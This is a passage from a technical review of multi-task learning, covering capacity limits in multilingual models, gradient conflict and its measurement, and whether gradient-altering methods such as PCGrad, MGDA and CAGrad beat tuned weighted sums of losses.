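The language experiments used BERT, an older text model, and Qwen3-8B. The original weights stayed frozen, and training changed only small added matrices called LoRA adapters, whose rank sets how many weights can be trained. When the four tasks were recognising paraphrases in four languages, S rose towards 2 without exceeding it. With BERT on a mixture of sentiment, paraphrase, commonsense and mathematics tasks, S was 2.22 at rank 2 and 2.00 at rank 16. With Qwen3-8B on mathematics, reading and logic, S reached only 2.05 before settling at 2.00.

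These figures measure accuracy on training examples and are less informative than the bit experiment. Each language task had its own examples, which the researchers paired at random. For random pairs, the average of A_i·B_j is approximately the product of the separate averages, so S depends only on the accuracies. One could learn as much by checking whether accuracy on a task changes with its partner. There is reasonable evidence that it does, and the larger adapters reduced the effect, but S can't be used to determine how much of the effect came from capacity.

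### Adding languages to a model of fixed size

Multilingual models provide evidence on a much larger scale. Predicting the next piece of a text can count as a separate task for each language. These tasks rarely contradict each other, because the text itself usually shows which language it is in. Languages with little text of their own often gain at first when others are added, but adding languages to a model of fixed size eventually lowers its performance on each of them. Researchers call this decline the curse of multilinguality, a phrase that *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) traces to a 2020 study by Conneau and colleagues.

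Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimated how much larger a model must be to avoid this decline. They trained models with 10 million to 8 billion weights on mixtures of up to 50 languages, giving each language in a mixture an equal share. They then fitted the loss on a language with the formula

L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the other letters stand for fitted constants. The second term measures the cost of limited size, and the third the cost of limited data.

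The fit gave φ = 0.11, so the loss due to limited model size grows slowly with the number of languages. It also gave ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when there are more languages, because text in one language also helps the model learn others. The way to cover four times as many languages with the least computation, without raising the loss on any of them, is to use 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language and about 3.8 times as much computation overall.

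By the same formula, going from 4 languages to 50 takes about 1.85 times as many weights. If languages had as little in common as the perpendicular tasks in the linear example, the same increase would take 12.5 times the width. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is for weights in a deep network and the second is for units in a single layer, but it suggests that a model can reuse most of what it learns across languages.

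The estimate of 1.4 is based on the loss that training reached, which may be higher than the lowest loss the model could achieve, so φ may reflect difficulty in training as well as a lack of capacity. Longpre and colleagues also sampled all languages equally, whereas real training data contain far more English than Swahili.

Two later studies tried to rule out a shortage of data as the cause of the decline. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) tested models that rewrite informal spellings in standard form. At twelve languages, performance was about 40% below its peak when the total amount of training data grew with the number of languages, and about 52% below when the total was fixed. More data therefore reduced the decline but did not remove it. The study uses "capacity" to cover fewer weights per language, less training per language and interference between languages,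 and its design cannot separate these effects.

*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of size. These models read text as images, and the researchers kept the data and computation for each language constant while adding languages. Performance on the original four languages fell on all five benchmarks. A larger model trained on many languages did better on every benchmark than the smaller model trained on four, so extra size can make up for the added languages. However, a larger model trained on only four languages might have done better still, so adding languages may still hurt performance at the larger size.

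The two largest comparisons differ on whether a shared script reduces interference between languages. Longpre and colleagues found that pairs of languages with the same script interfered less with each other than pairs with different scripts. In the pixel models, adding languages in a familiar script harmed performance about as much as adding languages in new scripts. This may be because ordinary models can reuse pieces of words across languages with the same script, while pixel models have no vocabulary of word pieces.

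*Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) notes that the decline mostly affects small models and cites a 2025 study by Foroutan and colleagues for the view that large ones may show little of it. According to *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment*, the same study also argues that the number of languages does no harm by itself, but that a model of limited capacity is harmed more by the noisy text typical of languages with little data. If so, cleaner data could reduce the size a multilingual model needs.

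There is also a theoretical argument that a model can represent many languages in little space. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) studies embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents the meaning of texts. It requires that every language preserve the same order of similarity between concepts, that translations lie closer together than different concepts do, and that no two embeddings be identical, and it proves that the number of dimensions needed under these conditions grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages.

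The construction joins two lists of numbers. The first represents the concept and is the same in every language, and the second is a short label for the language. The labels must be distinct, but similar enough to keep translations close together. The number of labels that meet these conditions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly all those in the world.

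The proof assumes that all languages express the same concepts with the same relations between them. Bafna and colleagues say that real languages may need additional dimensions for concepts that other languages lack. A more serious limitation for the question of size is that the theorem counts only the dimensions of the embeddings, not the weights that compute them. A model must learn each language's words and grammar to map a sentence to the right point, which may take many more weights even if the space of meanings hardly grows. The theorem is therefore compatible with the penalty for adding languages that Longpre and colleagues measured.

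Bafna and colleagues also trained small models on up to 100 languages under eight combinations of training and evaluation conditions. Embedding quality fell on every measure in four of the eight. In the other four, generally where the tested languages kept a lot of training text, at least one measure held steady or improved. Some of the decline that researchers attribute to limited capacity may therefore come from giving each language less text. Less text cannot explain all of the decline, because performance also fell in the pixel models, where each language kept the same amount of data.

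## Do conflicting gradients show that no joint solution exists?

Researchers often look for incompatible tasks by computing two tasks' gradients at the current weights and taking the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A negative cosine is called gradient conflict, and it means that a small gradient descent step on one task's loss increases the other's. Gradients can conflict even when the tasks have a joint solution, and they can also agree when no joint solution exists.

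For the first case, take a network with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and the losses

L_A = ½(u·w)² and L_B = ½(v·w)²,

with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6). Both losses are zero at the origin, so a joint solution exists. The gradients are (u·w)u and (v·w)v. At w = (1, −2) they equal (1, 0) and (−0.32, −0.24), and their cosine is −0.8. Joint training with equal weighting and small steps still goes from there to the origin, and the cosine stays at −0.8 all the way. Task B's loss rises from 0.08 to about 0.14 before it falls to zero, so the early part of the run looks like a trade-off between the tasks.

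Both tasks can improve at once even when their gradients conflict. For example, both losses fall along the straight line from (1, −2) to the origin. If both gradients are nonzero, some direction lowers both losses to first order unless the gradients are exactly opposite.

Gradients can also agree when no joint solution exists, as in the one-weight example with losses (w−1)² and (w+1)². At w = 5 the gradients are 8 and 12, so their cosine is 1 and a smaller w would reduce both losses. The gradients have the same sign until w falls to 1, where task A's loss is at its minimum, and have opposite signs only between w = 1 and w = −1.

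These examples differ in the lengths of their gradients, which the cosine ignores. In the two-weight example, both gradients shrink to zero as training ends. In the one-weight example, joint training stops at w = 0, where the gradients are −2 and 2 and cancel.

### Gradients that cancel

Under one condition, this kind of cancellation proves that there is no joint solution. The condition is that the losses are convex, or bowl-shaped: a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. A convex loss L_t with gradient g_t at w satisfies, for any other setting w*,

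g_t·(w − w*) ≥ L_t(w) − L_t(w*).

If w* minimises every task's loss, the right-hand side is never negative, so each gradient has a non-negative inner product with w − w*, the step from the common minimiser to w.

Now suppose that at some w a weighted average of the gradients vanishes,

Σ α_t g_t = 0,

where the α_t are non-negative and add up to 1. Averaging the inequality with these weights gives

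0 ≥ Σ α_t [L_t(w) − L_t(w*)].

No term in this sum can be negative, so every term is zero, and every task with a positive α_t is at its own minimum. So if the average gradient is zero but some task with a positive α_t is not at its minimum, no common minimiser exists. In the one-weight example, the gradients at w = 0 are −2 and 2, which average to zero, but each loss is 1 and its minimum is 0.

If the task losses are convex and their sum has a minimum, joint training can show whether a joint solution exists. The task gradients add up to zero at that minimum. A joint solution exists exactly when each gradient is zero there, rather than nonzero and cancelled by the others, and in that case training has found one.

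The same inequality also gives a lower bound on the tolerance. It holds for every setting of the weights, so none can have a lower weighted average loss than w. The tolerance must therefore be at least the weighted average excess loss at w, which is again 1 in the one-weight example. On a computer, the average gradient is rarely exactly zero. If its length is δ, moving a distance R from w can lower the average loss by at most δR, so a small δ weakens the bound only slightly unless the search covers a very large region.

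Sener and Koltun call a point Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the tasks' gradients on the shared weights is zero and each head's gradient on its own weights is zero. At any other point, some direction lowers every loss. *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019) states that for convex losses, the Pareto stationary points are the Pareto optimal ones. However, some stationary points are only weakly Pareto optimal, which means that no other setting improves every task at once. In the two-weight example, L_A is 0 and L_B is 0.18 at w = (0, 1). This point is stationary because the average can put all its weight on task A, whose gradient is zero, but the origin is just as good for A and better for B. To exclude such points, the proof requires a positive weight on a task that is not at its minimum.

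### Deep networks

In deep networks, whose losses are not convex, the proof holds only locally. A one-weight example is enough to show this. Let

L_A = (w−2)² and L_B = (w²−w−2)².

Both losses are zero at w = 2. At w = −½, the losses are 6.25 and 1.56, but the gradients are −5 and 5, so they cancel. This point is a local minimum of the summed loss, and gradient descent with small steps ends there from any negative starting point. Task B has a second minimum at w = −1, and training ends at a compromise between that minimum and task A's.

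Both losses are convex for all w below about −0.37, so the cancelling gradients show that this region contains no joint solution, but they do not rule one out at w = 2. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024), a survey, likewise warns that without convexity a Pareto stationary point need not lie on the Pareto front.

Nobody knows whether a real network has a convex region around its final weights, or how far such a region extends. Gradients that cancel at the end of joint training are therefore good evidence that this run has reached a compromise, but not that no joint solution exists.

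### When conflict does harm

Conflicting gradients can still affect training, even if they don't settle whether a joint solution exists. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write that conflicting gradients are "not detrimental on their own", because a small enough step along the summed gradient still lowers the summed loss. They expect harm when the gradients also differ greatly in length, so that one task's gradient dominates the sum, and the curvature is high, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the step. The step then mostly follows the dominant task's gradient. Because of the curvature, that task improves less, and the other deteriorates more, than their gradients predict.

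They measure the difference in length by

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²),

which is 1 for gradients of equal length and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. They then compare one ordinary joint step with one step of their method, PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Let φ be the angle between the gradients, t the step size, ℓ a lower bound on the curvature along the ordinary step, and L an upper limit on how fast the summed gradient can change. PCGrad's step leaves the summed loss no higher than the ordinary step does if

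cos φ ≤ −Φ, ℓ > ξL and t ≥ 2/(ℓ − ξL),

where ξ = (1 − cos²φ)·‖g₁ − g₂‖²/‖g₁ + g₂‖².

The theorem's condition on t requires a step size of at least 2/ℓ. When the curvature is at least ℓ, an ordinary step of that size overshoots and does not lower the summed loss. The theorem therefore covers only cases where the ordinary step is too long. A shorter step would also fix the problem, though training might then be slow.

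In the two-weight example at (1, −2), Φ is 0.69, so a cosine of −0.8 meets the first condition. The second condition requires ℓ ≥ ξL, which fails because ξ is about 1.25 and ℓ cannot exceed L, but ordinary joint training still works at this point.

Yu and colleagues also constructed a case where it does have trouble. Their two losses,

20·ln|½θ₁ + tanh θ₂| and 25·ln|½θ₁ − tanh θ₂ + 2|,

each form a deep, curved valley, with a floor that keeps the logarithms finite. The valleys meet near θ₁ = −2 once θ₂ exceeds about 6.4, and both losses are at their lowest there. The optimiser Adam, starting from (0.5, −3), entered the first task's valley and stalled at a point with all three conditions, although it had 500,000 updates. This is harmful conflict between tasks with a joint solution. It is also an extreme case, since the slope of a logarithm grows without limit towards the valley floor.

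Yu and colleagues looked for the same conditions in a real network by training one on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button, and taking measurements over the first 100 iterations. The curvature was positive throughout and rising. When the gradients conflicted, the condition cos φ ≤ −Φ usually held too, but it held less often once the PCGrad network began to solve the second task. This fits their account, but unequal gradients may equally be a symptom of one task being unsolved. When a network learned from labeled images of indoor scenes, training losses fell about as fast without PCGrad as with it. Yu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning and learning from labels may present different difficulties.

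### What the cosine measures

All this assumes that the measured cosine reflects how the tasks are related. A small physical system can be used to check this on tasks whose relation is known. Ibrahim (2026), in *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, simulated networks of electrical resistors in which the conductances serve as weights. The input is a pair of voltages, and the output is the voltage at another point. In task A, the target output is 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). In the second task, the targets for the same inputs are α and 1−α, so it contradicts task A for every α below 1.

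The gradients were aligned at α = 1 and opposite at α = 0, but the cosine varied widely in between. Suppose the network returns 0.5 for both inputs. At α = 0.75, the second task requires the same changes as task A, but half as large, so the cosine is 1 even though the tasks contradict each other. At α = 0.5, the second task's gradient is zero and the cosine is undefined. Near such a point, a slight change in the weights can make the cosine positive or negative.

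Ibrahim also drw 20 random second tasks for each of ten networks. Forgetting of task A correlated at −0.69 with the cosine at the start of the second task, and at −0.94 with a number that requires no gradient, the second task's desired output for (1, 0) minus its desired output for (0, 1). Ibrahim calls the cosine a "local diagnostic" of conflict, which seems right. When the tasks' desired outputs are available on the same inputs, comparing those is better.

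Noise also makes gradient conflict harder to measure. In a large network, researchers estimate gradients from small batches of examples. If each estimate is the true gradient plus independent noise of the same length, the measured cosine is about half the true one, because in a space of many dimensions the noise is nearly perpendicular to the true gradients and to the noise in the other estimate. If the noise is three times as long as the true gradient, a true cosine of −0.8 is measured as about −0.08.

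A cosine near zero is therefore ambiguous. In *TRINITY*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find three kinds of highlights in videos. The cosines between the tasks' gradients were negative early in training and then settled near zero, which they took to mean conflict was negligible. But *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) reports negative transfer between two tasks with an average cosine of −0.0002.

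### Tasks with different examples

The cosine may also depend on whether the tasks share examples. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, studied networks that predict properties of molecules, such as whether a compound is toxic in a particular test. The tasks shared a trunk but had separate heads. Zhang and Cheng averaged the gradient cosine for each pair of tasks over the last fifth of training and compared this average with the correlation between the two tasks' measured labels.

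When every molecule had a label for every task, the two measures agreed fairly well. Their correlation was 0.94 across the 351 pairs among 27 categories of drug side effects, and 0.65 across the 66 pairs among 12 toxicity tests.

Zhang and Cheng then reduced the overlap between tasks by splitting the molecules at random. Overlap is the number of molecules with labels for both tasks divided by the number with a label for either. The correlation between cosines and label correlations was 0.79 at full overlap, 0.70 at 50%, 0.53 at 40%, 0.25 at 30% and 0.15 at 10%. They put the midpoint of the drop at 29.7% and recommend an overlap of at least 40%, though the correlation at 40% was already well below that at 50%. They say this experiment used the side-effect data, but its 66 task pairs match the toxicity tests. In 21 standard molecular datasets, the median overlap between pairs of tasks was 7.8%.

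The exact threshold is not very reliable, because Zhang and Cheng computed the label correlations from the shared molecules only, so the correlations also became noisier as the overlap shrank. They estimate that this noise accounts for half of the decline.

Their theoretical claim that gradients from separate examples carry no information about how tasks are related is also too strong. Suppose two tasks draw large, separate samples from the same population of molecules. Each task's gradient is then close to its population average, and the cosine between those averages does not depend on whether the samples overlap. The random splits also came from one population, so the decline probably reflects noise from limited samples. This noise matters most late in training, when the gradients on the training data are small. When the tasks have different kinds of inputs, as they often do, the cosine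 also reflects differences between the inputs as well as between the tasks, and more data will not separate the two.

Even so, the cosine was somewhat useful for predicting the benefit of joint training when the tasks shared examples. Zhang and Cheng trained a joint network for each of the 66 pairs of toxicity tests and compared it with single-task networks. The benefit of joint training had a correlation of 0.71 with the cosine. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. The dividing line was slightly above zero, so a pair could do worse together even with no gradient conflict.

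Two tasks' gradients can conflict on every example and still agree on average. Suppose that, in a network with one weight, the gradients of two tasks are 2 and −1 on one image and −1 and 2 on another. They have opposite signs on each image, but both average ½. Jung, Kang and Han (2026), in *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning*, make the same distinction between single images and the whole dataset in a study of which images are worth labelling. Among 1,000 images of everyday scenes, training on those where the tasks' gradients conflicted most tended to reduce the loss most. Avoiding such images when choosing what to label gave worse results than ignoring conflict. Conflict on a single image may only mean that the network has not yet learned to handle that image.

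### Interference between successive steps

The cosine between two task gradients at one point is also weak evidence of what happens after the weights move. Two perpendicular weight updates can still change an output in opposite directions. If the output is 2w₁ + w₂, the update (1, 1) raises it by 3, and the perpendicular update (−1, 1) then lowers it by 1.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, looked for this effect in reinforcement learning with the language model Qwen3-4B. They ran 32 trials from the same starting weights. In each trial, they made one update on two mathematics prompts and then one on two chat prompts, with four responses per prompt. To keep the measurements manageable, they trained only the last block of layers and the output layer, about 2.5% of the weights. They defined damage as how much the chat update lowered the log-probability of fixed responses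 to other mathematics prompts.

They compared three possible indicators of this damage. The first was conflict between the mathematics and chat gradients at the starting weights. The second measured conflict separately in different parts of the network, so that opposing contributions could not cancel out. The third, which they call backtracking, measured how much the chat update raised the probability of tokens in a further set of mathematics responses that the mathematics update had just made less likely.

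The rank correlation with damage was −0.19 for overall conflict, −0.22 for conflict by part, and 0.40 for backtracking (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69). Of 16 plotted trials, nine had aligned gradients, and some of those nine had substantial damage.

These results are good evidence that the starting cosine was a poor guide in this setting, but weaker evidence about why. With two prompts per update, the gradients must have been noisy. Adam also rescales each weight's gradient, so the actual updates did not follow the directions that the cosine compared. The damage score was based on the probability of old responses, whereas the training reward was based on new ones. Backtracking avoids some of these problems because it uses the actual updates, but it can't be computed until both updates have happened. It also depends on the order and size of the updates, so it describes only one path through the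 weights, and that path may be bad even if the tasks have a joint solution.

Lin and colleagues also built a training method that uses the previous update to guess which tokens are about to rebound, and corrects for it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, its average score over mathematics, code, instruction following and chat was 0.482, compared with 0.430 for ordinary joint reinforcement learning. The method also gives one domain extra weight at each step, so the gain does not come from the rebound correction alone. On the smaller Qwen3-8B-Base, where they tested the parts separately, the average rose from 0.351 to 0.360 with the extra weighting alone and to 0.374 with both.

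## Do methods that alter gradients reach solutions that a weighted sum of losses misses?

In response to gradient conflict, researchers have proposed many training methods that change the tasks' gradients before combining them. The usual alternative, scalarisation, minimises a weighted sum of the task losses with fixed weights. Changing the gradients cannot create a joint solution that the network lacks, because the network's design and the data determine the losses at every setting of its parameters. It only changes the path that training takes through those settings. A different path could still lead to a joint solution that ordinary joint training misses or, where no joint solution exists, to a compromise that no fixed weighting reaches.

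### Three ways to combine gradients

Suppose that on the shared weights task A has the gradient g_A = (2, 0) and task B has g_B = (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict. Joint training that counts both losses equally subtracts a multiple of the average gradient, (0.5, 0.5), from the shared weights. For a small step, each task's loss falls in proportion to the inner product of its own gradient with this average. That inner product is 1 for task A and 0 for task B, so only task A improves.

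PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, first checks whether the inner product is negative. If it is, PCGrad replaces g_A with

g_A − (g_A·g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B,

and does the same for g_B, using the original g_A. Here the new gradient for task A is (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1), which is perpendicular to g_B. The new gradient for task B is (−1, 1) + ½(2, 0) = (0, 1), which is perpendicular to g_A. Their average is (0.5, 1). (Yu and colleagues add the two gradients, which only doubles the step.) With more tasks, PCGrad compares each gradient with all the others in random order and removes any conflicting part it finds.

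MGDA, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, dates from 2012, and Sener and Koltun adapted it to deep networks. It uses the shortest vector of the form Σ α_t g_t, where the α_t are non-negative and add up to 1. For two tasks, the weight on g_A is

α = (g_B − g_A)·g_B / ‖g_A − g_B‖²,

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. In the example α is 0.4, and the update is (0.2, 0.6). Whenever α lies strictly between 0 and 1, the shortest vector is perpendicular to the line that joins the two gradients, so both losses fall at the same rate. Each head simply follows its own gradient. Sener and Koltun also devised a faster version that works with gradients on the trunk's output instead of its weights. With 40 tasks, this cut training time from 430 hours to 16.

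Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, introduced CAGrad, which stays close to the average gradient g₀. Among all updates d with

‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖,

it picks the one for which the smallest of the inner products g_t·d is as large as possible. In other words, it does the most for whichever task improves least. With c = 0 it is ordinary joint training, and as c grows its direction approaches that of MGDA. With c = 0.5, the update in the example is (0.25, 0.75).

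| Method | Update | Rate of decrease, task A | Rate of decrease, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each of these updates is a weighted sum of the original gradients. PCGrad's, for instance, is 0.75g_A + g_B. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that PCGrad is always equivalent to rescaling the task losses by factors that change from step to step. The three methods are therefore joint training with varying task weights, and the question is whether varying the weights reaches solutions that fixed weights do not.

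### Where the methods stop

MGDA stops at any Pareto stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. With two tasks, PCGrad stops wherever the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because the projection then removes both of them. Yu and colleagues expect this to be rare in practice, since gradients from small batches are noisy. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad with c below 1 can stop only where the average gradient is zero, because elsewhere every update it may choose lowers the average loss if the step is small enough.

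In the one-weight example with losses (w−1)² for task A and (w+1)² for task B, which task does well under MGDA and PCGrad depends on the starting point. From w = 5, with small steps, MGDA stops at w = 1 and PCGrad just below it, so task A's loss is about 0 and task B's about 4. From w = −5, the outcome is reversed. CAGrad and ordinary joint training with equal weights end at w = 0 from either side, where both losses are 1. All these end points are Pareto optimal.

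MGDA can even miss a joint solution that ordinary joint training finds. In the two-weight example of the previous section, ordinary joint training goes from (1, −2) to the origin. With small steps, MGDA lowers both losses at the same rate, starting from 0.5 for task A and 0.08 for task B. Task B's loss therefore approaches zero while task A's is still 0.42, and the update vanishes along with task B's gradient. Kurin and colleagues note that practical versions of MGDA first rescale the gradients, which changes this path. They also prove that MGDA can stop at every point where training on the plain sum can, and at other points too.

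The methods can also succeed where ordinary joint training stalls. Liu and colleagues modified the problem with two steep valleys that Yu and colleagues had constructed. Ordinary joint training with the Adam optimiser got stuck from two of five starting points, while MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad reached a Pareto optimal point from all five. Altering gradients can therefore help on a difficult landscape, but researchers built this one for that purpose.

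### Comparisons with a well-tuned weighted sum

The first results on real networks favoured the new methods. Sener and Koltun trained a network to read two overlapping handwritten digits. With MGDA, it read 97.3% of the left digits and 95.9% of the right ones correctly, as good as two separate networks. With equal weighting, it read 96.5% and 95.0% correctly. No fixed weighting that they tried came close to MGDA. Yu and colleagues reported gains of more than 30 percentage points in reinforcement learning.

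If one network can match two separate ones on the digit tasks, it has found something close to a joint solution, and a joint solution minimises every positively weighted sum of the losses. The poor results of fixed weightings would then reflect how well those networks were trained or how well they generalised, not a limit of weighted sums. Two studies from 2022 examined this.

Kurin and colleagues trained networks on the unweighted sum of the losses, with the usual single-task precautions against overfitting, such as a penalty on large network weights and early stopping. They compared this approach with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods on four benchmarks: overlapping digits, street scenes, simulated robot tasks, and CelebA, which has 200,000 face photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. On CelebA, they tried three strengths of the weight penalty for every method. They chose models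 on validation data and reported results on separate test data, whereas several earlier papers had reported validation results.

No method consistently beat the plain sum of losses, which was also the fastest to run or close to it. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum. On 50 robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA. Kurin and colleagues suspect that the plain sum did badly in Yu and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments because the tasks' rewards were on different scales.

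Kurin and colleagues ran each method only three times on CelebA, so they could have missed small differences between methods. When they removed the precautions against overfitting, the plain sum quickly drove the training loss of each task towards its lowest possible value. Ordinary joint training therefore found a joint solution on the training data, to within a small tolerance. The remaining difficulty was doing well on new faces. Kurin and colleagues argue that when the gradient methods help with this, they do so by stopping short of the minimum, much as early stopping does. Consistent with this, MGDA had a higher training loss than the plain sum late in training.

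Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the task weights as well. They trained networks to translate from English into French and either Chinese, German or Romanian. For each pair of target languages, they tried nine weightings and six learning rates (the size of the training steps), for 54 models in total, and traced the curve of best compromises among them. They also tuned the learning rate for MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods, and trained all the models for a given pair for the same number of steps. They chose a small network to increase competition between the languages.

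None of the methods got beyond the curve traced by the fixed weightings. In most runs, the methods' task weights hardly changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights. For Romanian (0.6 million training examples) and French (41 million), a 30–70 mixture gave the best test loss on both languages. The gradient methods kept the weights nearly equal and did significantly worse.

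Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. When Xin and colleagues instead used that time to train a network four times as deep, the extra capacity improved the whole Pareto front. Altering gradients in these experiments only moved a network to a different point on the same front.

Poor tuning could explain many of the earlier gains. Xin and colleagues collected published error rates on CelebA, which ranged from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA and from 8.71% to 9.99% for scalarisation. In their own tests, the error was 9.23% for scalarisation, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA, and the learning rate mattered far more than the method. In the translation experiments, they simulated researchers who try only three widely spaced learning rates. The best result then varied six to seven times as much as it did between runs with different random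 seeds.

The two studies disagree about whether the task weights need tuning. On street scenes, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best compromises gave the pixel-labelling task less than a fifth of the weight. Kurin and colleagues got competitive results with equal weights, also on street scenes, but they could pick a different stage of training for each performance measure, which hides trade-offs between the tasks.

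Neither study tested CAGrad. Training 54 models to tune the weights for two tasks is a lot, and nobody can search all the weightings for 40 tasks. A method that found a good compromise in one run would be useful even if fixed weights could reach the same point. But which compromise is good depends on how much each task matters. When Xin and colleagues gave French 90% of the weight in judging the models, MGDA ranked above PCGrad, but the order reversed with equal weights.

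### Compromises that no weighted sum reaches

For convex losses, Xin and colleagues prove that every Pareto optimal point minimises some weighted sum with non-negative weights, so altering gradients cannot lead to a better compromise. The losses of neural networks are not convex, and Hu and colleagues replied by proving that weighted sums can miss Pareto optimal points even in linear networks with one shared layer. This happens only when the layer has fewer units than there are tasks, since otherwise a joint solution exists.

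Take a single shared unit and k tasks with linearly independent optimal predictions ŷ₁, …, ŷ_k. All the network's predictions lie along one direction, which an arrow s of length 1 can represent. With the best possible head, task i has an excess loss of

‖ŷ_i‖² − v_i, where v_i = (ŷ_i·s)².

The larger v_i is, the better the network does on task i. Let Q be the inverse of the table of inner products ŷ_i·ŷ_j. If we leave out directions s that waste part of the unit on patterns no task needs, the theorem says that the network can attain the values v₁, …, v_k exactly when

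Σ σ_i σ_j Q_ij √(v_i v_j) = 1

for some choice of signs σ_i = ±1, where the sum runs over all i and j. Each choice of signs gives a surface. Reversing all the signs gives the same surface again, so there are 2^(k−1) of them.

To prove this, let r_i = ŷ_i·s. As s ranges over the permitted directions, the vector r traces out the ellipsoid Σ Q_ij r_i r_j = 1. The loss depends only on the square of r_i, because a head can multiply the unit's output by a negative number, so we can replace each r_i by its absolute value. This folds the ellipsoid into the region where all coordinates are non-negative. Each pattern of signs gives one piece, and two pieces coincide if their signs are all opposite. Squaring the coordinates turns these pieces into the surfaces of the theorem.

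A weighted sum has its minimum at a point only if all the attainable losses lie on one side of a plane through that point. The weights determine the plane's tilt. Where two surfaces cross at an angle, the plane would have to be tangent to both, which is impossible, so no weighted sum can reach the crossing point even if it is Pareto optimal.

For example, suppose three tasks have optimal predictions of length 1, and each pair has an inner product of −0.2 (about 102 degrees apart). Three of the four surfaces cross at a balanced setting where every task has an excess loss of 0.64, and no other setting is at least as good on all three tasks and better on one. The network can also favour any one task, with an excess loss of 0.2 on that task and 0.8 on the other two. Averaged over these three lopsided settings, the excess loss on each task is 0.6. So for any weights that add up to 1, at least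 one lopsided setting has a weighted sum of 0.6 or less, and the balanced setting, at 0.64, never minimises the weighted sum. Minimising the largest of the three excess losses, which is not a weighted sum, could find the balanced setting. This changes the objective without editing any gradients.

Hu and colleagues also determined when weighted sums can reach the whole front. With one shared unit, they can if changing the signs of some of the optimal predictions ŷ_i leaves no two with a negative inner product. In the example, at least one pair stays negative whichever signs are changed. With k−1 units, the condition is that the same kind of sign change leaves no negative number in Q. Hu and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, and that they are also necessary under two technical assumptions about the shape of the front. For three tasks, the proof does not need those assumptions.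 For random, independent predictions, the chance of meeting the one-unit condition shrinks very quickly as the number of tasks grows. The theory does not cover widths between 1 and k−1.

Two tasks always meet the condition, since reversing the sign of one prediction turns a negative inner product into a positive one. The trade-off curves of Xin and colleagues all involve two tasks, so if deep networks resemble linear ones in this respect, those experiments could not have revealed the problem. CelebA has 40 tasks, but there Xin and colleagues compared only average errors, which show little about the balance between tasks.

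One way around the problem is to keep two trained networks and, for each input, choose one at random, with probabilities t and 1−t. The expected loss on each task is then the average of the two networks' losses, weighted by t and 1−t. These averages fill in the hollows between the surfaces, so weighted sums can reach every point on the new front. In the example, using each lopsided network a third of the time gives an expected excess loss of 0.6 on every task, which is better than the balanced network's 0.64. However, this method needs several settings of the weights instead of one.

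Hu and colleagues tested their theory on data from a robot arm. A linear network with one shared unit had to predict three torques, chosen so that the condition fails. They computed the exact minimum of the weighted sum of losses for 100,000 random weightings. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where the network does well on only one or two tasks, while MGDA found compromises in the middle. However, when they allowed randomisation, mixtures of networks beat MGDA's compromises.

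A further test suggests that MGDA does not reliably find balanced solutions. Hu and colleagues ran it from 300 random starting points, but their plot leaves out the 102 runs in which the squared error on some task was above 1. They had scaled each torque to a variance of 1, so always predicting the mean would have given an error of 1. About a third of the runs therefore did worse than predicting the mean on at least one task.

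Hu and colleagues do not dispute the experiments of Xin and colleagues, and the two sets of results are compatible. Minimizing a weighted sum of losses cannot reach some compromises, at least in linear networks that are too small for three or more tasks. Nobody has shown that this limitation explains a gain from altered gradients in a large nonlinear network.

### Comparisons since 2025

Two newer methods report clear gains, but their inventors measured them against plain mixing or equal weights and not against tuned ones.

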